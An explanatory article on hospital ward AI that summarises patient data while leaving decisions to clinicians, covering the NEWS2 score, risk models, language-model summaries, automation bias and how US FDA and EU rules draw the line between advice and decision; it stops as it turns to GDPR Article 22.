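# AI that summarises hospital ward data but leaves decisions to clinicians: design limits and over-reliance

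## Ward data and the systems that summarise them

Hospitals increasingly use software that condenses a patient's electronic record into something a nurse or doctor can absorb quickly, such as a score, an alert, a coloured risk display or, in newer products, a page of prose written by a large language model. These systems are described as advisory, meaning that they inform staff but take no clinical action themselves. Hospitals and vendors argue that this makes them safe, because a clinician reviews the output before anyone acts on it and a wrong output should therefore do no harm. Judging that argument requires knowing what the software condenses and what a clinician would have to look at to catch a mistake.

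### What a ward records, and who reads it

A general ward is for inpatients who need nursing and daily medical attention but not the minute-by-minute monitoring of intensive care. Nurses measure vital signs: breathing rate, oxygen saturation, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and level of consciousness. They also chart fluids, urine, pain and the medicines they give. The laboratory sends back blood results. Doctors, nurses, physiotherapists, pharmacists and visiting specialists write notes. All of this is ward data, and the hospital keeps it in the electronic health record (the record, for short), its digital file on each patient.

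Few hospital staff read a patient's whole file. A nurse starting a shift wants the latest observations and the medicines due. The doctor on the morning round wants overnight events, blood results and yesterday's plan, and the pharmacist wants the prescriptions. An emergency team called to a patient they have never met needs information from every part of the file within minutes.

Ward measurements can be hours apart. In its 2017 report on the early warning score that English hospitals use, the Royal College of Physicians set a minimum frequency for observations. Patients with entirely normal readings are checked every 12 hours, and those with slightly abnormal readings every 4 to 6 hours. Hourly checks begin only when readings are clearly worrying, and only the sickest patients are monitored continuously. A patient who seems a little unwell at 10 pm may therefore not be checked again until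 4 am. The College cites surveys that link about a third of potentially preventable deaths in the UK to poor clinical monitoring.

Eske Aasvang, an anaesthesiologist at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen, compared ward monitoring in an interview with Medtech Insight to a pilot who opens his eyes once every six or eight hours. He co-founded a company that sells continuous monitoring, so he has an interest in the comparison, but the College's own intervals support it. Continuous monitoring creates a different problem, because pulse and blood pressure change whenever a patient walks or gets out of bed. Aasvang estimates that this produces around 200 alerts per patient per day without filtering. He also describes wards with one nurse for 20 patients. That nurse would face 4,000 unfiltered alerts a day, nearly three a minute.

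Shift changes add to the difficulty, because each one passes the patient to somebody who knows her only from the record and a few spoken sentences. The Royal College of Physicians describes a review of national incident reports by the UK's emergency physicians, which found that inadequate handover to ward teams was a recurring reason for unsafe transfers. The quantity of text is another difficulty, though figures on how many notes lie behind one summary are scarce. In *Epic AI*, by KLAS Research, a firm that surveys hospitals about their software, one director reported 880 generated summaries for 11,000 notes, an average of 12.5 notes each. That figure comes from a single customer and may mix wards with clinics.

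### A worked example: the NEWS2 score

Synthesis, meaning the combining of many pieces of ward data into one output, is older than AI. Its most familiar form is the early warning score, which nurses can work out with a paper chart and mental arithmetic. The Royal College of Physicians introduced the UK's version, the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), in 2012 and revised it as NEWS2 in December 2017. Before NEWS, hospitals used various local scores with different measurements and weights, so a nurse who changed hospital, or even ward, could meet an unfamiliar one.

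NEWS2 covers six vital signs and whether the patient is receiving extra oxygen. Each reading falls into a band worth 0 to 3 points, and the nurse adds up the points. The readings below are for an invented patient, a woman on a general medical ward. The bands come from the Royal College of Physicians' chart, *The NEWS scoring system* (2017).

| Measurement | Her reading | Band on the chart | Points |
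|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory rate (breaths a minute) | 22 | 21–24 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 94% | 94–95% | 1 |
| Air or extra oxygen | Room air | Air | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 105 | 101–110 | 1 |
| Pulse (beats a minute) | 112 | 111–130 | 2 |
| Temperature (°C) | 38.3 | 38.1–39.0 | 1 |
| Consciousness | Alert | Alert | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **7** |

She has a moderate fever, a quick pulse and slightly fast breathing, but no single reading reaches the 3 points that would prompt an urgent review by itself. The score adds up the points for each vital sign because acute illness usually disturbs several at once.

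A total of 7 is the emergency threshold. Under the Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017), the nurse immediately informs the medical team, at the level of specialist registrar (a doctor well into specialist training) or above. A team with critical care skills, including someone who can manage an airway, assesses her urgently. Staff monitor her vital signs continuously and consider moving her to a high-dependency or intensive care unit. If the team suspects infection, which her temperature makes likely, a score of 7 or more also puts her in the high-risk category for sepsis, the body's life-threatening response to infection, according to Primary Care Notebook, a reference site for clinicians. The total determines who must come and how quickly, but those clinicians decide on diagnosis and treatment.

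The bands have fixed cutoffs, and several of her readings are close to one. With a pulse of 110 instead of 112, she would score 6, which calls for an urgent review but not an emergency team. If her respiratory rate were also 20, she would score 4, and a registered nurse would decide whether to involve anyone else. A hurried count could easily be off by two breaths and two heartbeats a minute, which is enough to change the response from emergency to routine.

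NEWS2 has a second oxygen scale for patients who retain carbon dioxide and can be harmed by too much oxygen, most of whom have chronic lung disease. On that scale, her 94% on room air scores 0 and her total drops to 6. The College wants a competent clinician to choose the scale and record the choice in the notes, so even this simple score requires some judgement before the points are added up.

If the patient also had chronic kidney disease, her score would still be 7, the same as for a woman with healthy kidneys and the same readings. The College's working group considered adding points for existing illnesses but decided against it, because the score was meant to be generic and many diseases have their own scoring systems. It also left out urine output, since most inpatients do not need it measured, and was not convinced that older age should add points. These were defensible choices for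 a tool that had to work on paper on every ward, but they mean the emergency team must learn about her kidney disease from the blood results, an old clinic letter or the patient herself. The team needs to know because kidney disease changes the safe dose of several common antibiotics and the amount of fluid she can tolerate.

The score adds 2 points for extra oxygen at any flow rate, so a patient whose need rises from two litres a minute to ten may score the same throughout. During the COVID-19 pandemic the College told staff to treat any rise in oxygen needs as a reason to call for help, and its page on *The National Early Warning Score* still gives this advice. The 2025 scoping review *Modifications to the National Early Warning Score 2* adds that the score takes no account of trends and applies the same definition of normal to every patient.

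Still, NEWS performs well for such a simple score. Before its launch, researchers tested it on nearly 200,000 sets of observations from about 35,000 admissions to one UK hospital. It was better than 33 other scores at identifying patients who, within 24 hours, would have a cardiac arrest, go unexpectedly to intensive care or die, the events studies usually count as deterioration. The College nonetheless calls the score an aid to assessment and "not a substitute for competent clinical judgement", and tells staff that their concern about a patient should override a low score if they think the patient needs more help.

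### Three forms of output

NEWS2 produces a *score or alert*. In many hospitals, a nurse now enters the observations and the electronic record calculates the total, then sends a message if it crosses a threshold. The output applies to a particular moment and usually comes with an expected response. Anyone who doubts the total can recalculate it in a minute.

A *continuous risk display* shows an estimate of how likely each patient is to deteriorate, as a percentage or a colour beside each name on the ward list, and updates it as new data reach the record. The estimate comes from a risk model, a formula fitted to past patients. Developers collect many old admissions and note, for a given hour in each, what the record contained and whether the patient deteriorated within, say, the next day. A computer then adjusts the weight of each item in the record until the predictions match what happened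 as closely as possible. If the model is well calibrated, about 12 of every 100 patients given a risk of 12% will deteriorate.

Such a formula can use far more than seven items. Computer scientists at Durham University built one from more than 170,000 admissions to Salford Royal Hospital, using vital signs and the notes that emergency staff write when a patient arrives. At the same rate of false alarms, their model identified 92% of the patients who later deteriorated, compared with 13% for NEWS2. The size of that gap depends on the false-alarm rate the researchers chose, and they measured it on hospital data, not on a ward where staff worked with the tool. Still, the gap explains the appeal of such models. A 2025 research protocol, *Improving the Predictive Accuracy of the National Early Warning Score 2*, makes the same case more cautiously, arguing that NEWS2 predicts poorly beyond 24 hours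 and that digital records make it practical to add routine data that no paper chart could handle.

A *written summary* is a passage of text about the patient, such as an overview of the admission so far, a handover note for the next shift or a draft of the discharge letter. It is written by a large language model, a program trained on enormous quantities of text to predict the next word and then trained further to follow instructions. The hospital's software gathers entries from the record and passes them to the model with an instruction to summarise the admission. The model then generates the summary a word or so at a time, with each word depending on the entries and the text so far. It does not calculate a total or estimate a risk. Its only information about the patient is what the software passed to it.

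In *On the Purpose of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine*, Drudi, Matta and colleagues make a similar distinction for intensive care between AI as a "sentinel" that watches for deterioration and as a "synthesizer" that writes a coherent clinical narrative.

The woman with kidney disease has a NEWS2 of 7, which does not take her kidneys into account. A risk model that uses blood results may give her a higher figure than it gives a patient with the same vital signs and healthy kidneys, but the display may show only the figure, without the reason. A language model can write "known chronic kidney disease", which is more useful than either number. It can do so only if one of the entries it received mentions the disease, and even then it may leave it out.

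Risk scores and written summaries also go wrong in different ways, so clinicians have to check them differently. One patient's outcome cannot confirm or refute a 12% risk of deterioration, so the model has to be checked against the outcomes of a large group. A sentence in a summary can be false, and a doctor can find that out by opening the note behind it, although the summary was meant to save that work.

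### How widely hospitals use them in 2026

Early warning scores are close to universal in the NHS. By 2017, surveys had found that over 90% of its hospitals used one and more than 75% used NEWS. NHS England has since endorsed NEWS2 for hospitals, and the Royal College of Physicians still lists it as the current version. Risk models are common in the United States, where about seven in ten hospitals had a predictive model in their patient records by 2024, most often to estimate risks for inpatients.

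Written summaries started later and are spreading faster. *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports a survey in which 31.5% of American hospitals had generative AI of some kind in the record, and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 28% of physicians used AI to generate chart summaries, up from 12% in 2024. The 28% includes physicians in clinics and private practices as well as on wards.

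Much of the American growth runs through Epic, the country's leading supplier of electronic records. The company said in March 2026 that more than 85% of its customers use its AI in some capacity, according to TechTarget's *Epic doubles down on AI growth with rapid capability expansion*. That figure includes billing tools, so it is weak evidence of AI use on wards. A more informative example is Providence, a system of 51 hospitals, which is introducing one Epic tool that writes overviews of hospital admissions and another that drafts discharge summaries, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Providence launches 12 Epic AI tools*.

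Ward staff seem to want these summaries more than clinic staff do. *Epic UGM FOMO generator SF03 tale of 2 environments* (Lin, 2026), a physician's notes from an Epic users' conference, describes one health system's pilot of chart summaries. Use in the outpatient clinics fell quickly, while the inpatient teams were delighted, especially with the drafted account of the hospital stay. The version Lin saw drew mainly on notes, so it might have missed blood results that nobody had written about. A conference presentation is weak evidence, but the result is plausible because ward patients generate new entries every day and their care passes to a new team several times before they go home.

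Nurses use a different mix of AI tools from doctors. *KLAS Arch Collaborative 2026 Report* (Pennic, 2026) gives survey data from 12 organisations that run Epic. Nurses mainly used AI to summarise a shift or a patient's stay (30%), while physicians leaned towards tools that draft visit notes. HN Reliance Foundation Hospital in Mumbai told the Financial Express that AI now supports nearly 90% of its progress notes and handovers, that nursing handover takes about half as long as before, and that clinicians review every AI-generated note before it enters the record. The hospital did not say how thorough that review is. In the American survey, fewer than a quarter of the clinicians who had adopted AI tools agreed that they had been adequately trained to manage AI-generated content.

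## What makes a system advisory

Whether a product is advisory depends on where the line falls between informing staff and deciding for them. Engineers faced this question in cockpits and control rooms long before hospitals had language models. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided tasks into four stages so that designers could decide how much to automate at each one. They warned that automation changes people's work rather than simply reducing it.

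### Four stages of automation

The stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The care of the invented woman on the medical ward, who has a fever and a NEWS2 of 7, involves all four in one evening. A nurse gathers information by counting her pulse and breathing. Adding up the points is analysis, because the total is information that no single reading contains. The nurse then chooses to call the registrar and carries out that choice by picking up the phone. When the emergency team arrives, it goes through the same stages again, from listening to her chest to giving an antibiotic.

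A machine can take over one stage of decision-making and leave the rest to people. In *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025) advise designers to choose the degree of automation separately for each stage.

When a patient arrives on a ward, staff compare the hospital's prescriptions with the medicines the patient takes at home. *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation*, a review of software for this job, matches the job's three core tasks to the first three stages: compiling the home medicines, spotting discrepancies and resolving them. For the invented woman, software might find a blood pressure tablet in a letter from her family doctor, flag that it is missing from the ward chart and propose restarting it. Restarting it could harm her, since a doctor may have stopped it on purpose because she has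 a fever and a systolic pressure of 105. Changing the chart would be the fourth stage.

An advisory system leaves the fourth stage to people. It may automate any of the other three, so the definition covers both a screen that collects the day's blood results and a program that names a drug and a dose. The table matches the usual ward outputs to the stages. For contrast, its last row is a closed-loop insulin pump, which measures blood sugar and adjusts the insulin by itself.

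| Output | Gathering | Analysing | Choosing an action | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS2 on a paper chart | Nurse | Nurse, by fixed rules | Staff, guided by the College's response table | Staff |
| NEWS2 alert from the record | Nurse takes readings, software collects them | Software | Staff, guided by the same table | Staff, after the software sends a message |
| Continuous risk display | Mostly software | Software | Staff | Staff |
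| Written summary | Software | Software | Staff, unless the text proposes a plan | Staff |
| Closed-loop insulin pump | Device | Device | Device | Device |

Writing a summary involves more than gathering information, even though the result may seem only to repeat what others wrote. A dozen notes do not fit into one paragraph, and picking the facts that matter is a judgement about the patient's condition. The summary may also reach the third stage without any sign to the reader. If it ends with "continue antibiotics, consider discharge tomorrow", the reader cannot tell from the sentence whether the model copied a consultant's plan or generated one.

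Researchers do not agree on where advice ends. Rokach (2026), in *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, sorted 8,532 registered trials of medical AI into four levels of autonomy. Level 1 systems run silently and do not influence care. Level 2 systems give advice, and clinicians keep full authority. Level 3 covers automated prioritisation and alerts, and level 4 systems adjust treatment without a person reviewing each change. A ward alert therefore goes beyond advice on this scale, yet level 2 has a subcategory for outputs that trigger a clinical action without mandatory review, which few clinicians would call advice.

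Far more trials concerned prognosis, which belongs to analysis, than treatment recommendation (4,324 against 768). Only 184 trials reached level 4, and 68% of those concerned blood sugar. These counts are approximate because language models did most of the sorting from registry descriptions.

### The review argument

Most of what hospitals buy for their wards therefore stops short of acting on patients, and the case for its safety rests on the person who acts instead. Hospitals seldom set this case out step by step. It has four premises:

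1. The system takes no clinical action itself.
2. Its output shows what it rests on, so a clinician can check it.
3. Clinicians who look at the output notice its errors.
4. Ward staff have the time to check the output and the freedom to overrule it.

The conclusion is that machine errors do not reach patients unreviewed.

All four conditions have to hold, and small shortfalls compound. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 1,000 summaries contain a serious error. If staff have time to check half of the summaries against the record, they will check about 10 of the 20 with errors. If they notice eight of those errors, 12 still get through, including two in summaries that were reviewed. Review does not guarantee that an error is caught, so the safety argument holds only if the reviews are good.

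A system is advisory only if its output never affects a patient without a decision by someone who could have chosen differently. Whether this holds depends on the product's settings and the hospital's rules as much as on the model.

Premise 2 requires more than a visible result. NEWS2 meets it easily because its total is quick to recalculate. A 12% risk shown beside a patient's name does not meet it if the display gives no reasons. A written summary can include source links that let a doctor open the note behind a sentence, but there is no link for a fact the summary leaves out. To meet the premise, a summary would need some way for doctors to see what the software received and what it dropped.

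Premise 3, which is about attention, would be true if clinicians always formed their own view of the patient and compared the output with it. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, argue that human vigilance is too unreliable to depend on for this. One reason is that vigilance can decline when software works well. AHRQ, the American government's agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that when AI rarely errs, clinicians may become less vigilant and miss the few errors that occur. A doctor who has read 200 correct summaries has learned to expect the next one to be correct. The agency adds that keeping humans "in the loop" is not enough, because AI output also shapes the judgement that is supposed to correct it. Psychologists call the tendency to give such output too much weight automation bias.

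Premise 4 concerns the ward, not the software. One hospital director reported to KLAS Research an average of roughly a dozen notes per summary. If a doctor needs 30 seconds to check each note, a full check takes six minutes per patient, or two hours for a round of 20, so a summary that needs a full check saves no time. Staff need freedom as well as time, because a nurse who doubts an alert also needs permission to act on that doubt without fearing a reprimand.

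*Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) summarises the legal scholar Nicholson Price's argument that rushed care leaves little room for the oversight that current rules expect, especially in poorly funded hospitals. In the short term, he wants regulators and hospitals to give reviewing clinicians clear and limited roles, supported by training and monitoring. In the long term, he would stop relying on constant review and evaluate medical AI as a tool that has to be safe on its own. This long-term proposal abandons the argument from clinician review and would require much stronger evidence about the software than an advisory label does.

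### Six hard cases for premise 1

Whether a system takes no action is harder to settle than it sounds, as the invented woman's case shows. Of the four premises, it seems the easiest to check by looking at what the software does, but a supplier could describe every arrangement below as advisory.

Suppose the record pages the emergency team as soon as the woman's total reaches 7, without waiting for the nurse. Calling a team is an action, even though nobody has touched the patient yet. The committee that set the threshold, not the nurse, decided that she would get a team. The nurse might have counted the pulse again, found 110 rather than 112, and asked for an urgent review instead. Hospitals have a good reason to automate the call, because a junior nurse may hesitate to wake a registrar at 3 am. The team will also examine the woman before treating her, but nobody reviews the decision to call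 them or its effect on the patient they have just left.

A draft can become an action by default. Suppose software writes a patient's progress note overnight and files it at 8 am unless somebody edits it first. The draft gives "no significant past medical history", and the morning is busy, so no doctor opens it. The note enters the record without any clinician deciding that it should, and the record cannot show whether a doctor agreed with it or never saw it. Everyone who reads the file later will rely on the note, and the software that generates the next summary may use it too. The hospital could fix this by keeping drafts out of the record until a clinician signs them, which would make the system advisory without changing the model or the text.

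Premise 1 fails in both of those arrangements. In the next four it holds to the letter, and the harm can still happen.

Suppose a registrar reads a summary of a patient he has never met. It mentions fever, a suspected chest infection and a blood pressure on the low side, but leaves out her kidney disease, so he prescribes an antibiotic at the usual dose. He chose the treatment using facts the software had selected. Every sentence in the summary is true, so reading it more carefully would not have helped him. Goodman, Yi and Morgan warned in the medical journal JAMA that errors in AI summaries could affect clinicians' decisions, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2024). They want standards for summaries that go beyond accuracy and include tests for small but clinically important errors, as EHRIntelligence reports. This summary might well pass a test of accuracy alone. A tired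 colleague might also forget to mention the kidney disease at handover, and a doctor should check kidney function before prescribing many antibiotics. But relying on that check makes the patient's safety depend on whether the registrar has the time and a reason to look beyond the summary.

It is harder to judge whether the sorted list is advisory. Earlier in the evening, with a pulse of 110 and 20 breaths a minute, the woman scored only 4. One doctor was covering 30 patients, using a list sorted by predicted risk, and she was ninth. At 20 minutes a patient, she waited two hours and 40 minutes. The doctor decided to follow the list, and its developers had decided what it should predict, perhaps transfer to intensive care within a day, but nobody decided that this woman should wait until nearly midnight. A mistake in her ranking would have kept the doctor away from her, and checking the patients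 at the top would not have exposed it.

A doctor who goes by bed number knows that the order has nothing to do with how sick patients are, so she asks the nurses who looks sickest. A risk list gives her less reason to ask, though she needs some order and going by bed number would probably be worse.

The software could instead suggest one dose of the antibiotic, already ticked on the order form and reduced for the woman's kidneys. This would have prevented the registrar's mistake, and clinicians ask for it. *Barriers to and Facilitators for Acceptance of Comprehensive Clinical Decision Support* found that 17 of 22 staff who treat chest injuries wanted such tools to appear automatically with orders already ticked. One example they gave was a dose adjusted to how well the kidneys filter the blood. Nurses and early-career clinicians expected the most automated version to make them more efficient,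 and 8 of the 11 physicians also wanted room for clinical judgement.

When the box is already ticked, the software has chosen the dose and the doctor has consented to it. That consent means something if the doctor could have arrived at a different dose. But the estimate of kidney function comes from a blood test, and yesterday's result may be out of date in a patient who is getting sicker by the hour. To catch that, the doctor has to work out the dose herself, which the tool was meant to spare her. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, a legal article, distinguishes assisting systems, whose suggestions a professional may take or leave, from partly automated ones, which make the medical decision and ask for human input only in certain instances. The ticked box is formally an assisting system, but how often doctors untick it would show whether it works as one.

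A hospital rule can remove clinicians' choice without any change to the software. Suppose that policy requires staff to take blood cultures and start antibiotics within an hour whenever a patient with a suspected infection scores 7. The software only analyses data, and people do everything after that. But the managers who wrote the policy have already made the choice for every patient who reaches the threshold, and the nurse and doctor on duty only carry it out. Such rules can save lives, because delay in treating sepsis is dangerous, but they also carry any errors in the score into patients' treatment. Scientific American describes how nurses saw that an imperfect product "could become policy" with Epic's tool for predicting sepsis. Later evaluations found the tool substantially less accurate than its marketing claimed, although Epic says that studies in clinical settings found better outcomes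 and that it has since released a second version.

Staff concern can override a low NEWS2 score. For the score to remain advisory, a rule that requires treatment at a high score must also allow exceptions, such as letting a doctor record why a patient does not need antibiotics.

### Organising information or deciding

Hospitals and suppliers answer such cases with the general argument that organising information is not deciding. San Juan Regional Medical Center in New Mexico began using Wellsheet, a program that summarises charts and links them to treatment guidance, in January 2026. Carlo Hallak, the physician who oversees information services there, says in TechTarget's *Clinical AI gains ground in a resource-constrained hospital* that the software organises information and does not direct treatment. Anup Warrier, who heads medical services at the Baby Memorial Hospital group in India,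 told The New Indian Express that language models often present information without turning it into action, and that the clinician "remains the safety net".

There is a good argument that selecting facts about a patient is different from making decisions about their care. Every way of presenting a patient leaves something out. A junior doctor selects facts when describing a case to a consultant, and the paper NEWS2 chart has no box for kidney disease, yet the chart does not make decisions. Having one identifiable person sign the prescription also matters for accountability.

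The reply fits some uses better than others, though. In the same interview, Warrier expects AI to suggest next steps when a laboratory result is abnormal, which he says can reduce unnecessary escalations and give junior clinicians structured guidance. Suggesting a next step belongs to the third stage, choosing an action. If a case isn't escalated, the senior doctor never hears about the patient, and a wrong suggestion has to be caught by the junior clinician who needed the guidance.

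Sokol and colleagues call "decision support" a misnomer because the tools rarely support reasoning and instead present ready-made conclusions that compete with the user's judgement. They distinguish assistance, in which people accept or reject what the software proposes, from augmentation, in which the software might lay out several options with the consequences of each. For the woman's antibiotic, augmentation could mean showing two or three doses, each with the kidney function it assumes, though these would take longer to read than a single dose. The article by Sokol and colleagues is a perspective, not a trial, and argues from psychology and the example of sepsis, so it does not establish that doctors would choose better with augmentation.

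Critics are right that choosing which data to show settles part of a decision, but paper charts do this too. The difference is whether staff can allow for what is left out. NEWS2 always omits kidney disease, so doctors learn to look for it elsewhere. A language model may mention it in nine summaries and omit it from the tenth, after the first nine have led the doctor to stop checking elsewhere.

The dispute has practical consequences, because a manufacturer can describe almost any product as advisory. In *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, Khan and Saeed (2026) contrast a formalist reading, which goes by the purpose the manufacturer declares, with a functional one, which also considers whether the software can influence decisions about individual patients. They favour the functional reading, provided that the software works on an individual patient's data and its influence is reasonably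 foreseeable. On this reading, they write, a worklist that reorders patients' scans by suspected disease may count as influencing decisions, while a dashboard of total throughput would not. By the same reasoning, the list that put the woman ninth would probably count too, whatever its label.

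## Where the law draws the line between advice and decision

Regulators have to decide whether a product's declared purpose or its actual influence makes it more than advice, a question Khan and Saeed raise. If a summary or warning counts as a medical device, its maker usually has to produce evidence of safety and performance. Otherwise, it may reach wards without any outside examination.

### United States: four criteria

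Congress drew the American line in December 2016, in the 21st Century Cures Act. The Act removed some software from the legal definition of a medical device, and so from device regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Decision-support software escapes the definition only if it meets all four criteria, which appear in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
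2. Its maker intends it to display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. Its maker intends it to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its maker intends it to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, and does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

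Criterion 4 is close to the second premise of the review argument, that the output shows its basis. Congress in effect accepted that federal review is unnecessary when a clinician can check the basis of a recommendation. But the criterion concerns what the maker intends, so a product could meet it on a ward where nobody ever opens the underlying notes. The FDA can ask for usability testing when it doubts a product. At a town hall in March 2026, transcribed in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said the agency had no specific recommendations on what that testing should include.

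The FDA explains how it reads the criteria in non-binding guidance. It replaced the 2022 version on 6 January 2026, then reissued the new one on 29 January with a small correction, which deleted leftover references to time-critical decisions from the pages on criterion 3. The correction completed a change in why the FDA objects to urgent software. A chart that the FDA published for the earlier guidance listed time-critical outputs under criterion 3, alongside risk scores, and the FDA's objection was that they direct clinicians when they should only support them. Urgency now counts only against criterion 4, and the FDA's objection is that clinicians have no time to check.

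The FDA reasons that a professional facing a critical, time-sensitive task is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of a recommendation. It also cites automation bias, which can lead people to follow wrong advice or to miss something because no prompt appeared. It says this bias grows in urgent situations because the user cannot adequately consider other information. Software that provides every explanation the agency recommends can therefore still fail criterion 4 if the clinician would have no time to read them.

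The only reference the agency gives for the effect of urgency is a 2004 aeronautics conference paper by M. L. Cummings, which is thin support for a rule about hospitals. The Act mentions neither time pressure nor automation bias. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the 2022 version, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that it imposed conditions without a clear basis in the statute. The same complaint could be made about the time test. But the Act does require that clinicians be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, and a registrar with 90 seconds and a 12-page explanation cannot do that. The agency's reading is weaker for an output that is quick to check. Its list of regulated devices includes software that analyses patient information to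 detect a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and raises an alarm. Read literally, that would cover an automatic NEWS2 alert, although a nurse can redo the sum in a minute.

### Leniency for a single option

The 2026 guidance is more lenient toward software that offers one answer. Under criterion 3, the FDA expects software to give clinicians options, such as a prioritised list of treatments, rather than a specific output or directive. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules. The software is still legally a device, and the agency could end this leniency without a vote in Congress.

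One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. The dose already ticked on the order form for the woman with kidney disease is a similar recommendation. The leniency might cover such a tool if she were stable. But her NEWS2 of 7 and suspected infection make the decision urgent, so the tool would probably fail criterion 4, and the leniency would not apply.

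A single recommendation seems likely to lead to over-reliance because it gives the reader nothing to compare it with. The agency can reasonably reply that when only one treatment is sensible, inventing alternatives would waste time and could mislead. But the maker is the first to judge whether only one treatment is sensible, and makers have a commercial reason to think so.

### Two ward products under the American test

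The table applies the criteria to two products a ward might buy. The verdicts are inferred from the agency's examples and are not rulings on real products.

| Criterion | Summary of the admission, for the morning round | Alert for deterioration within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No images, signals or patterns | Met if it uses notes and single test results | Not met if it analyses hourly pulse and oxygen readings |
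| 2. Medical information | Met | Not met if the input is a pattern |
| 3. Supports the professional | Met, unless it gives a specific directive | Not met, because it gives one specific output |
| 4. Independent review | Met if staff can see what it used and what was missing | Usually not met, because staff lack time |
| Probable status | Not a device | Device |

The summary does well on criterion 3 because the FDA lists patient data reports and summaries among the outputs that satisfy it. An FDA official said at the town hall that language models may meet criterion 4 if they sufficiently enable independent review. The guidance recommends that the maker identify the inputs, describe in plain language how the software works and how it was validated, and alert the user to missing or corrupted data.

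These recommendations would help with only some of the summary's possible errors. If the software never received the clinic letter that mentions the woman's kidney disease, a notice that it had received no outside letters would help the doctor see where to look. If it received the letter but the model left out the disease, no input would be missing and the notice would be blank. Criterion 4 also concerns the basis of recommendations, so there is less for it to test when a summary appears to give less advice. A plain account of the admission may contain no recommendations, yet an omission from it can lead to the wrong dose.

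Intended use also matters. A vendor can describe its summary as a tool for routine rounds, and an emergency team can then open it beside a collapsing patient because it is the quickest thing to read. Time-critical use would have counted against the product if the vendor had intended it, but here it is attributed to the hospital.

Two FDA examples relevant to the deterioration alert differ only in timescale. Software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can benefit from the leniency, but the FDA intends to oversee the same software as a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. In a third example, closer to the ward, software analyses hourly pulse and oxygen readings from the record to identify deterioration and alert staff. The FDA considers that this software fails all four criteria.

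At the town hall, the FDA official said that some software warning of harm within 24 hours could still meet criterion 4, and that use in acute care does not automatically make software a device. Whether software meets the criterion depends on how much time the clinician has. A doctor who reads a figure at 8 am while planning the day may have hours to look through the chart, while one who gets an alarm at 3 am may have a few minutes. A maker who wants to stay outside the device rules therefore has a reason to sell the display without the alarm.

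The frequency of observations also matters, because the agency treats routine vital signs taken at separate encounters as ordinary medical information but repeated measurements as a pattern, and it admits that there is a continuum between the two. Nurses check ward patients more often as their condition worsens, which moves the readings closer to a pattern. Software meant to track patients as they deteriorate will therefore end up with hourly readings that count against it.

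### European Union: oversight as a design duty

Under American law, a clinician's review can in some cases replace regulation. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, instead requires makers of high-risk systems to provide for human oversight. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess the product. EU device rules usually require this for software that informs diagnosis or treatment.

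Article 14 requires makers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output in any situation, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name, especially with systems that supply information or recommendations for human decisions, as advisory systems on a ward do.

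The FDA cites automation bias as a reason to deny some software an exemption. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, overseers should be aware of it. Awareness is a modest goal, because a doctor who knows she tends to trust the software too much can still do so at the end of a night shift. Article 14's right to disregard the output is more substantial, since it would rule out a product that blocks an order until the clinician accepts its suggestion.

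These duties do not yet bind makers of medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For AI in regulated products, which include medical devices according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the start date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. For stand-alone uses that the Act lists separately, such as employment and education, the duties apply from 2 December 2027.

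Many ward systems may remain exempt for longer. A system placed on the market before the rules start to apply to it must comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Suppliers of systems that write summaries may find it hard to rely on this exemption, because they often replace the underlying language model and a new model could well count as a significant change. European Union legislators also allowed the Commission, the EU's executive, to limit Articles 9 to 15, including Article 14, where product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission must specify those cases by 2 August 2027.

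A separate Commission proposal, quoted by CPME (2026), the standing committee of European doctors, would go further and move medical devices to the part of the Act's annex where most high-risk duties no longer apply directly. The July regulation moved machinery there but left medical devices where they were. If legislators adopt the proposal, Article 14 will affect ward software only to the extent that device law incorporates it.

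### When a score is itself the decision

EU data protection law already applies, and one of its rules could reach further into ward practice. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Hospitals would normally argue that the article does not apply because a nurse or doctor decides, but the German credit agency SCHUFA made much the same argument and lost.

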